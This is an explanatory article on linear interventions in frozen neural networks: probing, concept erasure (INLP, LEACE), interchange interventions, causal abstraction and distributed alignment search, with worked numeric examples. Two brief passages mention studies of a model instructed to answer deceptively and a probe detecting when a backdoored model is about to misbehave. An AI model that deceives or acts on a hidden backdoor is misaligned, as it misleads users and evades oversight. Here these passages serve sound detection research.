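# Linear interventions on frozen neural representations: interchange interventions, distributed alignment search and low-rank representation finetuning

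## Hidden states, subspaces and the difference between storing and using information

A linear intervention on a neural representation changes the intermediate values that a trained neural network computes as it processes an input. It changes them only along a few directions, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values. The weights, which are the parameters that training adjusted, stay frozen. Researchers use these interventions to learn which information a network relies on and to change its behavior without retraining it.

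The simplest such method deletes a piece of the network's internal state. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces that piece with the corresponding one from a run on a second input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used these swaps to test whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find which piece to swap. Low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning (LoReFT), from *ReFT* (2024), learns what to write into the state so that the model does a chosen task.

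### The state and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors. A hidden state, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, each hidden state has 896 numbers.

Current language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not overwrite the state. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer k as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

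m = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = m + MLP(m)

The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. At any layer, this sum equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An edit at one layer therefore stays in the sum and is available to every later layer, unless something downstream cancels it.

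The sum also has no preferred axes. One could rotate the residual stream's coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same computation. Single numbers can matter inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but no such function acts on the residual stream itself. A concept is therefore more likely to lie along a direction that mixes many of the numbers in h than to correspond to a single one.

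A direction is a vector of length one, and the coordinate of h along it is the dot product of the two. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of linearly independent directions among them. Suppose the rows of a matrix R are r directions that are perpendicular to one another, which makes them orthonormal. Rh lists the r coordinates of h in the subspace the rows span. The transpose Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged, and RᵀRh is the projection of h onto the subspace, meaning the part of h that lies in it. The remainder, h − RᵀRh, is perpendicular to the subspace.

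The hope that intervening on a few directions will be enough rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction. Under this hypothesis, the coordinate of h along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and raising it pushes the output towards the concept. The best-known early example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a network uses, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that represent token positions in concentric layers. A weaker version covers only some concepts, but it is hard to refute because a defender can always say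 that a failed case is not one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Some counterexamples are harder for linear interventions to handle than others. The days of the week lie on a circle, so a two-dimensional subspace can hold them, although a single direction can't. Concentric layers are harder because no direction separates an inner layer from an outer one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) accept that such cases may need nonlinear maps and treat the choice of map as an empirical question. How well a linear method works also depends on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its hidden states could tell black discs from white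 ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but could tell "mine" from "yours" 99% of the time.

### Why a probe does not show use

Those Othello classifiers were linear probes, which predict a property of the input from a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Researchers freeze the network, fit the probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones. High accuracy means that the property is present in the state and easy to extract.

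A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the network never uses it. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates. One is about formation, the path from the input to the hidden state, and the other is about use, the path from the hidden state to the output. A probe gives evidence only about formation, because fitting it requires just hidden states and labels. Replacing all the weights in the later layers with random ones would not change the probe's score.

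Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that encoders can store information that their training task doesn't require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of ordinary data. They then probed both sets of encoders for tense, using sentences in which it varied. For one recurrent encoder, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy after training on the past-tense data and 82.9% after training on the ordinary data, where guessing gives 50%. (The probe had a small hidden layer, so it was not strictly linear, but the argument does not depend on linearity.) Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. When the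 encoder was trained on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A hidden state can also influence a network's answer even when probes decode the relevant information from it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the states at the image patches containing objects influenced the answer, though probes recovered the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the states at the same patches, but those states had no causal influence on the answer. A plausible reason is that by then attention had already copied the count to the position from which the network produces its answer.

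Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer-grained test on a larger model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, they broke the hidden state into 16,384 features. They then made two rankings of the features, one by how closely they align with the probe and one by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones.

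The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues picked them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrows, to 12% against 8.5%, when they choose features on half of the data and test on the other half. The low figure for the probe's own features is more informative. Those features have some effect on the output, but how closely a feature aligns with an accurate probe is a poor guide to its effect.

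Probes are still useful for detection, which only requires that the signal be present in the hidden state. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detects when a language model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Supporting a claim about how the network reaches its answer also requires changing the state and seeing what happens.

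### One formula for the edits

The methods share a form. With h as the state before the edit and h′ as the state after it,

h′ = h + Rᵀ(z − Rh)

Here Rh holds the r coordinates that the state has now, and z holds the r numbers that should take their place. The bracket is the change in each coordinate, and Rᵀ turns that change back into a vector of full length. The methods differ in where z comes from:

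- Deletion sets z = 0, which removes the projection of h onto the subspace.
- An interchange sets z = Rh_source, where h_source is the state at the same place in a run on a second input, the source. The input under study is the base.
- Adding a steering vector, a fixed push in one direction, sets z = Rh + c, provided that the vector lies in the subspace.
- LoReFT sets z = Wh + b, where training chooses the matrix W and the vector b, as well as R.

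Only r coordinates change, whatever z is. Because the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so Rh′ = Rh + (z − Rh) = z, and the new coordinates are exactly the requested ones. For any direction u perpendicular to all the rows, Ru = 0, so the added term contributes nothing along u and h′ has the same coordinate along u as h. A rank-one edit to a state of 896 numbers therefore leaves 895 coordinates unchanged. If r equals the full length of the state, an interchange copies all of h_source. This is whole-state patching, which involves no choice of subspace.

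The notation for the swap varies between papers. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), for instance, subtracts the base state's projection from the base state and then adds the source state's projection. Multiplying out the formula above gives the same expression.

A two-dimensional hidden state can illustrate these interventions. Let R = (0.6, 0.8), a single direction, and let h = (1, 2) and h_source = (3, 1). The coordinate of h along R is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and that of h_source is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The interchange raises the coordinate of h by 0.4 by adding 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) to h. For LoReFT, let W = (0, 1) and b = 0.5, so that z = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. For steering, let c = 1.

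| Edit | New coordinate z | Edited state h′ | Coordinate along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | (1, 2) | −0.4 |
| Deletion | 0 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.4 |
| Interchange | 2.6 | (1.24, 2.32) | −0.4 |
| Steering | 3.2 | (1.6, 2.8) | −0.4 |
| LoReFT | 2.5 | (1.18, 2.24) | −0.4 |

Each intervention changes both numbers in the state but not the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The source state's coordinate along that direction is 1.8, which the interchange does not copy. The resulting state, (1.24, 2.32), combines one coordinate from the source with one from the base, so the network produced it on neither input. LoReFT writes only along R, but W multiplies the whole of h, so the value it writes can depend on information from outside the subspace.

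The example also shows the difference between storing and using information. Suppose that the coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) tracks the tense of a sentence perfectly, and that the next layer computes only 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the state. A probe would find tense without error, but every edit in the table would leave the layer's result at −0.4, because (0.6, 0.8) lies in the null space of the layer's weights, the set of directions that have no effect on its result. If the layer computed h₁ instead, the interchange would change its result from 1 to 1.24. Because an edit's effect depends on the later layers, it can be evidence about whether they use the information, which a probe's accuracy cannot.

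### What an effect is evidence of

Researchers disagree about how good that evidence is. Geiger, Lu and colleagues hold that a network uses a variable if swaps have the effects that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a learned swap can produce an effect that comes from the method used to choose the subspace rather than from the network. Work that follows *ReFT*, such as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), treats control as a goal in itself and counts an edit as successful when the model does what its user wants without losing its other abilities. These views differ on how much a change in output after an edit reveals about how the network works without edits.

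## Deleting and swapping: two tests of whether a representation is used

If a network needs a piece of information, deleting it from the hidden state should make the network do worse. But it is hard to remove only that information. An interchange intervention is a more specific test, because researchers can predict a particular new answer and check whether the network gives it.

### Deleting what a probe can find

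*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses linear probes to choose which directions to delete. INLP trains a linear classifier, with weights C, to predict the property from h, then projects every state onto the null space of C, so that this classifier can no longer distinguish the labels. A new classifier can often still predict the property from the projected states, because several directions may each predict part of it. INLP therefore repeats these two steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The final edit sets z = 0 in h′ = h + Rᵀ(z − Rh), where the rows of R span the directions of all the classifiers.

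Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on vectors for words with a male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy in separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of deletion. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP had removed the gender information that a linear classifier could detect, but much remained in a form that a nonlinear network could in principle use.

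In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the grammatical properties it represents. They deleted a grammatical property from BERT's final hidden states and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

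| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
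| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries from the state quite well, yet deleting this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Deleting coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for the random control. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the drop in model accuracy, although six data points are too few to settle whether the two are related.

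The damage from deleting part-of-speech information also had a plausible pattern. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words from BERT and repeated the test, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence, because INLP deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional states and the random control did nearly as much damage.

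### Deleting less

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear deletion prevents every linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if it makes the average hidden state the same for every label. Equal averages are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each state with the average for its label cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss. After that replacement, the classifier gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

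Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

h′ = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean state over the dataset. The matrix S whitens the states, meaning it transforms them to vary equally in all directions. P projects the result onto the directions that correlate with the label, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula needs only means and covariances, so there is no need to train classifiers repeatedly.

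To see why the whitening matters, suppose the states have two coordinates, both with mean zero, and the average state differs between labels only in the first. An ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE sets it to the best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which is uncorrelated with the label. If that prediction is half the second coordinate, LEACE turns (3, 2) into (1, 2), while the ordinary projection gives (0, 2). LEACE therefore doesn't quite fit the formula for the other edits, since it measures the state along one direction and changes it along another.

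When deleting information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's states, LEACE lowered the rank of the states by 17, while INLP lowered it by 360 and still left some linear information behind. This difference changes the results of amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original tests with both methods. Each random control deleted as many directions as the method beside it. The entries give BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.1% before deletion.

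| Deleted property | INLP (%) | Random control for INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random control for LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those two results are no evidence of use. With LEACE, targeted deletion did more damage for all three, which supports the original qualitative conclusion. But the losses were only 7, 23 and 4 points, compared with the 87, 82 and 32 that Elazar and colleagues had found. Even the LEACE comparison may slightly overstate the evidence for use, because directions that separate parts of speech probably account for more of the variation between states than random directions do, and deleting them might do more damage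 for that reason alone.

Because LEACE removes so little, it can also delete a property at every layer in turn. Belrose and colleagues fitted each layer's edit on states that the earlier edits had already changed. Deleting parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method, which also makes the property linearly unreadable, raised the loss to 3.24, so more than half of its effect came from other damage. LEACE may cause other damage too, since it raised the loss of another model, Pythia 12B, from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting from token frequencies alone gives a loss of 2.66, so losing parts of speech seems unlikely to account for the whole increase.

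### How a deletion can mislead

Deleting directions from a representation tests whether the network needs them. If accuracy falls more than it does after comparable random damage, the network needed something in the deleted directions. It is harder to establish that the network needed the intended property, because other information may correlate with that property.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analysed this problem for INLP in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose a network classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the positive reviews in the dataset tend to be long. A probe for length may then rely partly on the direction for sentiment, since sentiment helps predict length. INLP will delete that direction, the network will do worse, and a researcher may conclude that the network was using length. They show that, in the worst case, the first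 projection destroys the feature needed for the task and leaves the feature it was meant to remove intact.

Elazar and colleagues tried to check for such collateral damage by restoring the deleted labels. They attached a vector for the correct label to each edited state and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to between 93% and 97% for five of the properties, but only to 74% for dependency labels, so INLP had probably removed other information along with the dependency labels. Even a full recovery does not rule out other damage because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for it.

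Correlations can also hide information that a deletion was supposed to remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that LEACE guarantees equal averages over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each group that matters to the task. Take a coordinate that is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with all four groups the same size. The averages for women and men are both zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But anyone who knows the profession can read the gender from that coordinate, and so could a network that represents profession. Unchanged behavior after the deletion is therefore no evidence that such a network ignores gender.

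A similar error arises when two components compute the same quantity and either is enough for the right answer. Deleting either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network needs neither. Later layers can also recover deleted information, so a deletion early in the network may have little effect on the output. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they removed the same property from the upper layers, the probes lost 17 to 46 points.

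### Swapping one value for another

Even a clean deletion shows only whether the network needs a property, not what the network does with it. Someone who thinks a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them can test this more detailed hypothesis by changing the intermediate sum from one value to another.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this task. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm computes an intermediate sum P = X + Y and then the output O = P + Z. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain part of the hidden state holds P. With 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 6 + 1 + 7 as the source, an interchange intervention tests it as follows:

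1. Run the algorithm on the source, where P = 6 + 1 = 7.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set P to 7. The output is 7 + 4 = 11.
3. Run the network on the source and save the part of the state that supposedly holds P.
4. Run the network on the base, put the saved part in place of the corresponding part, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Check whether the network answers 11.

The correct answers are 9 for the base and 14 for the source, so neither input would normally lead to 11. Other hypotheses about the same part of the state predict other answers:

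| What the swapped part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 11 |
| Y + Z | 10 |
| X + Z | 16 |
| X only | 13 |
| Y only | 7 |
| Z only | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 14 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |

A deletion would separate these hypotheses less clearly, because most of them predict only that the network will get the sum wrong. One swap isn't enough either. If the source were 6 + 1 + 8, the hypotheses X + Y and Y + Z would both predict 11. Researchers therefore run many swaps and look for pairs of inputs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

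### When an algorithm describes a network

The theory behind this test treats the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. The algorithm's variables are X, Y, Z, P and O, and the network's are the numbers it computes. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, if P is set to 7, it no longer depends on X and Y, but the algorithm still adds Z to it.

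An alignment connects the two models by assigning each variable in the algorithm its own set of variables in the network. The sets do not overlap, and some of the network's variables can be left out. The alignment also includes a function that translates the values of the network variables in these sets into values of the algorithm's variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use these terms to define constructive abstraction. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under an alignment if, for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers,

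τ(L_I(x)) = H_τ(I)(τ(x))

L is the network, or low-level model, and H is the algorithm, or high-level model. The input to the network is x, and I is an intervention on the network. L_I(x) stands for all the values the network takes when it processes x under I. The alignment supplies the translation τ, so τ(x) is the algorithm's version of the input and τ(I) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The left side is the result of running the network on x under I and then translating its values. The right side is the result of running the algorithm on τ(x) under τ(I). In the example, x is the text "2 + 3 + 4 =", I inserts part of the state from the source run, and τ(I) sets P to 7. Both sides must end with 11.

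The inserted state means 7 because the network produced it on an input for which the algorithm's P is 7, and τ assigns meanings on that basis. A state that no input produces has no translation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues gave this as the reason for using values from real runs when they proposed the test in 2021. We can also reject an alignment without a swap if the aligned part of the network has the same values on two inputs for which P differs, because no function can translate those values correctly.

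### Why swaps test more than task accuracy does

Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set D of base and source pairs,

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (number of pairs in D)

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The addition task has 1,000 inputs and therefore 1,000,000 ordered pairs, of which only 1,000 match an input with itself. Perfect accuracy on the task guarantees correct outputs for only those 1,000 pairs. If IIA is 100% over all the pairs, the network also combines part of one computation with the rest of another exactly as the algorithm would.

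A network can pass the first test and fail the second. The example that Geiger, Wu and colleagues give computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are, with rounding,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose someone proposes that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first value. The algorithm now has two true inputs and returns "true". In the network, h₁ = 0.60 comes from the source and h₂ = 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false", and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under this alignment.

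This is the only failure for h₁ among the 16 pairs, so IIA is 94%, and a researcher who tested only a few pairs could easily miss it. The swap fails because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes them. Rotating the hidden state back gives coordinates that hold one input each, and swapping those always succeeds. A failed swap between neurons may therefore mean only that the test used the wrong axes, which is the reason to learn a rotation.

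### The first tests on language

The first experiments on language models copied existing vectors or groups of neurons, searching through the possible locations instead of learning a rotation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts did this in 2020 with a BERT model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Some pairs contained a negation, which reverses the inference. For example, "there is a dog" implies "there is a mammal", but "there is no mammal" implies "there is no dog".

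The proposed algorithm first computes the relation between the two words, stores it in an intermediate variable, and then reverses it if the sentences contain a negation. Copying the right vector from one example to another should therefore transfer the relation between the words, while the base still determines whether to reverse it. The swaps had this effect on subsets of the examples, which is why the paper's title says that such models "partially embed" theories of word meaning and negation.

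In 2021 Geiger, Lu and colleagues moved to sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". An algorithm for these sentences has many more intermediate results, and each gives a separate hypothesis to test. They found that a BERT model matched parts of the algorithm's structure, while a simpler baseline network matched none of it. The matches are evidence that BERT computes some of the intermediate results on at least some inputs, but they don't show that it carries out the whole algorithm. The mismatches don't rule that out, because searching among groups of neurons can miss a variable spread across overlapping groups, as Geiger and colleagues later pointed out.

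### Putting the methods in one theory

For partial matches like these, Geiger and colleagues define a graded measure of faithfulness in *Causal Abstraction*, meaning how accurately the algorithm describes the network's computation. A researcher has to choose how to compare the algorithm's results with the network's, which interventions to sample and how to combine the scores. IIA scores each swap as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, then takes the average. In the "and" network, the average is 94%, but the worst-case score is 0. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical set of inputs might reasonably prefer the worst-case score.

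The theory also sets two conditions for parts of a hidden state to be separable. Interventions on different parts must give the same result in any order, and a later intervention on the same part must erase the effect of an earlier one. Setting coordinates in perpendicular subspaces meets both conditions, so a subspace can play the same role as a single neuron. Adding a steering vector fails the second, because adding it twice moves the state twice as far.

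Deletion, patching and steering then become tests of different high-level models. The model for deletion has an input, an output and a switch that records whether the concept has been deleted. With the switch on, it predicts a particular loss of ability and no other change. Because it has no variable for the concept's values, deletion can show, in this theory, whether a network uses a concept but not how. Patching a whole state can test a high-level model in which the input affects the output only through that state. If that model is right, patching in the state from a source input reproduces the source input's full effect on the output. Testing anything more specific, such as an intermediate sum, requires a high-level model with a variable for it.

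For steering, the researcher matches each push on the state with a change in the high-level model. This can describe how to control the network, but Geiger and colleagues argue that control is weaker evidence about the network's reasoning than a successful swap is. A successful swap gives some control, because it shows how to change the output in a predicted way, but control doesn't guarantee that a swap will succeed. If a coordinate has the same value on every input, pushing it with a steering vector could change the output, while swapping it between inputs would never change anything.

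Even when the methods share one framework, researchers must still choose a standard of abstraction. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that the field has several closely related definitions and no consensus on when to use each. They also propose a stricter definition that requires each mechanism of the algorithm to correspond to a particular arrangement of the network's components, a requirement that swaps judged only by the final output do not test.

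### What a successful swap leaves open

A high IIA applies only to the inputs in the sample, and the network may work differently on others. Pîslar and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using learned subspaces of 256 dimensions. Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could locate only the full sum. In between, each partial sum fitted some of the swaps, and X + Y fitted best. They concluded that at a given layer the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and proposed assigning different algorithms to different inputs. This raises accuracy, but one can always increase IIA by leaving difficult inputs unexplained, so the number means little unless one also knows how many inputs the hypothesis covers.

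A swap also tests only the variable it replaces. Successful swaps of P = X + Y support the claim that the later layers use this part of the state as the algorithm uses P, but they don't show where the network stores Z or how it computes P. Any other intermediate variable in the algorithm needs its own swaps.

Rival algorithms are harder to exclude, because infinitely many algorithms compute the same function. In the GPT-2 experiment, the hypothesis that the swapped subspace holds X + Y + Z had an IIA of 100% at every layer, even the early layers, where the three numbers were still separate. Copying all three numbers from the source produces the same answer as copying their sum, so the perfect score shows that the subspace carries enough information to determine the answer, but not that the network has already added the numbers. Swapping X, Y and Z separately can distinguish the two cases,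 because if the state held only the sum, it would be impossible to change X while keeping Y and Z.

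## Distributed alignment search: learning which subspace to swap

Swapping a neuron in the two-neuron "and" network failed on one pair of inputs because each neuron mixes the two inputs. In a network that small, anyone who knows the weights can work out better axes by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the axes by gradient descent, so researchers can use it on networks too large to analyze by hand.

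### One swap on two sets of axes

The network rotates its inputs x₁ and x₂ by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Rotating the hidden state back gives two new coordinates,

y₁ = 0.940h₁ + 0.342h₂

y₂ = −0.342h₁ + 0.940h₂

which equal x₁ and x₂. The table sets the swap that failed beside the same swap on the new coordinates. The base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the algorithm's answer is "true".

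| | Swapping the neuron h₁ | Swapping the coordinate y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | h = (−0.342, 0.940) | y = (0, 1) |
| Source | h = (0.598, 1.282) | y = (1, 1) |
| After the swap | h = (0.598, 0.940) | y = (1, 1), so h = (0.598, 1.282) |
| Output | 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26 | 0.598 + 1.282 − 1.8 = +0.08 |
| Answer | false | true |

Suppose we swap the coordinate along a direction at some angle to the h₁ axis. Any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees succeeds on all 16 pairs of inputs. An angle of 0 degrees gives the neuron swap, which fails on one pair. At 45 degrees the direction is that of h₁ + h₂, the only quantity the output depends on, so the swap copies the source's answer. That is correct for the pair in the table. But with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the network would answer "true", while the algorithm would have only one true input and return "false". A search for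 the right direction therefore needs some pairs for which copying the source's answer is wrong.

### The swap as a formula

In a larger network, let Q be a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, as many as there are numbers in h. Qh then lists the coordinates of h on the new axes, and Qᵀ turns them back into the original ones. The researcher assigns a separate group of the new coordinates to each of k variables in the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. Let Pⱼ be the operation that keeps the coordinates in group j and sets all others to zero, with P₀ keeping the unassigned ones. If sⱼ is the hidden state on the source input for variable j, the distributed interchange intervention is

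h′ = Qᵀ(P₀Qh + P₁Qs₁ + … + PₖQsₖ)

A distributed interchange intervention rotates the base and source states, replaces each variable's coordinates in the base with those from that variable's source, and rotates the result back.

With a single source, the formula reduces to the interchange h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs₁ − Rh), where R contains the rows of Q assigned to the variable. The short online note *What is DAS doing?* equivalently describes DAS as learning a projection rather than a rotation. If the base state is (a, b, c, d), the source state is (e, f, g, h) and the subspace spans the second and third axes, both descriptions give (a, f, g, d).

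The result of a swap therefore depends only on the subspace, not the axes inside it. Multiplying R by any r × r orthogonal matrix U gives different axes for the same subspace, but (UR)ᵀ(UR) = RᵀR, so every swap has the same result. So when DAS finds a 256-dimensional subspace for a variable, the 256 individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. For the same reason, it makes no difference that the software also allows reflections, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

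### Learning the rotation

Researchers judge a subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. But gradient descent cannot maximise IIA directly. A small turn of the axes usually changes no answers, as with the angles between 14 and 23 degrees, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy loss

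L(Q) = −Σ log p_Q(y* | base, sources)

Here y* is the algorithm's output after the swap, p_Q is the probability the network gives y* after the matching swap on its hidden state, and the sum runs over the training examples. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9.

Training changes only Q, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. To update Q, the method backpropagates the loss through the network's later layers. This is the main difference from a linear probe, whose training ignores those layers. Because DAS is trained to produce the same kind of effect that researchers then cite as evidence, critics ask how much of the effect comes from the network rather than from training Q.

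An ordinary gradient step would leave Q no longer orthogonal. Qᵀ would then fail to undo Q, and the edit would stretch the state as well as swap part of it. Geiger and colleagues avoid this with the PyTorch library's function *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, which builds an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained trainable numbers. For a square matrix, the default is the matrix exponential Q = exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). Q is always orthogonal because Qᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). The function can also use the Cayley map, Q = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, or a product of reflections.

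In two dimensions, A contains one free number, the angle of rotation. In d dimensions it contains d(d − 1)/2, which is 120 for a layer of 16 neurons and 294,528 for one of BERT's 768-dimensional states. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, reduces this number by learning only the directions to swap. The other directions aren't needed because the formula for h′ uses only R. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model does addition, also uses this low-rank version.

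The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Write down an algorithm that might describe the network, and choose the variables to test.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates for each variable.
4. Sample a base and one or more sources. Run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variables set to their values from the sources, and record its output y*.
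5. Run the network on the same inputs, swap the chosen coordinates under the current Q, and let the later layers finish.
6. Compute the loss over a batch of such examples and adjust Q to reduce it. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the loss stops falling.
7. Measure IIA on new pairs, and compare it with the IIA of rival algorithms.

### What the analyst still chooses

DAS uses gradient descent to replace the search over groups of neurons, but the researcher still has to make the choices in steps 2 and 3. They have to propose the algorithm and be able to generate inputs for which its variables take different values. DAS can then score this hypothesis against others.

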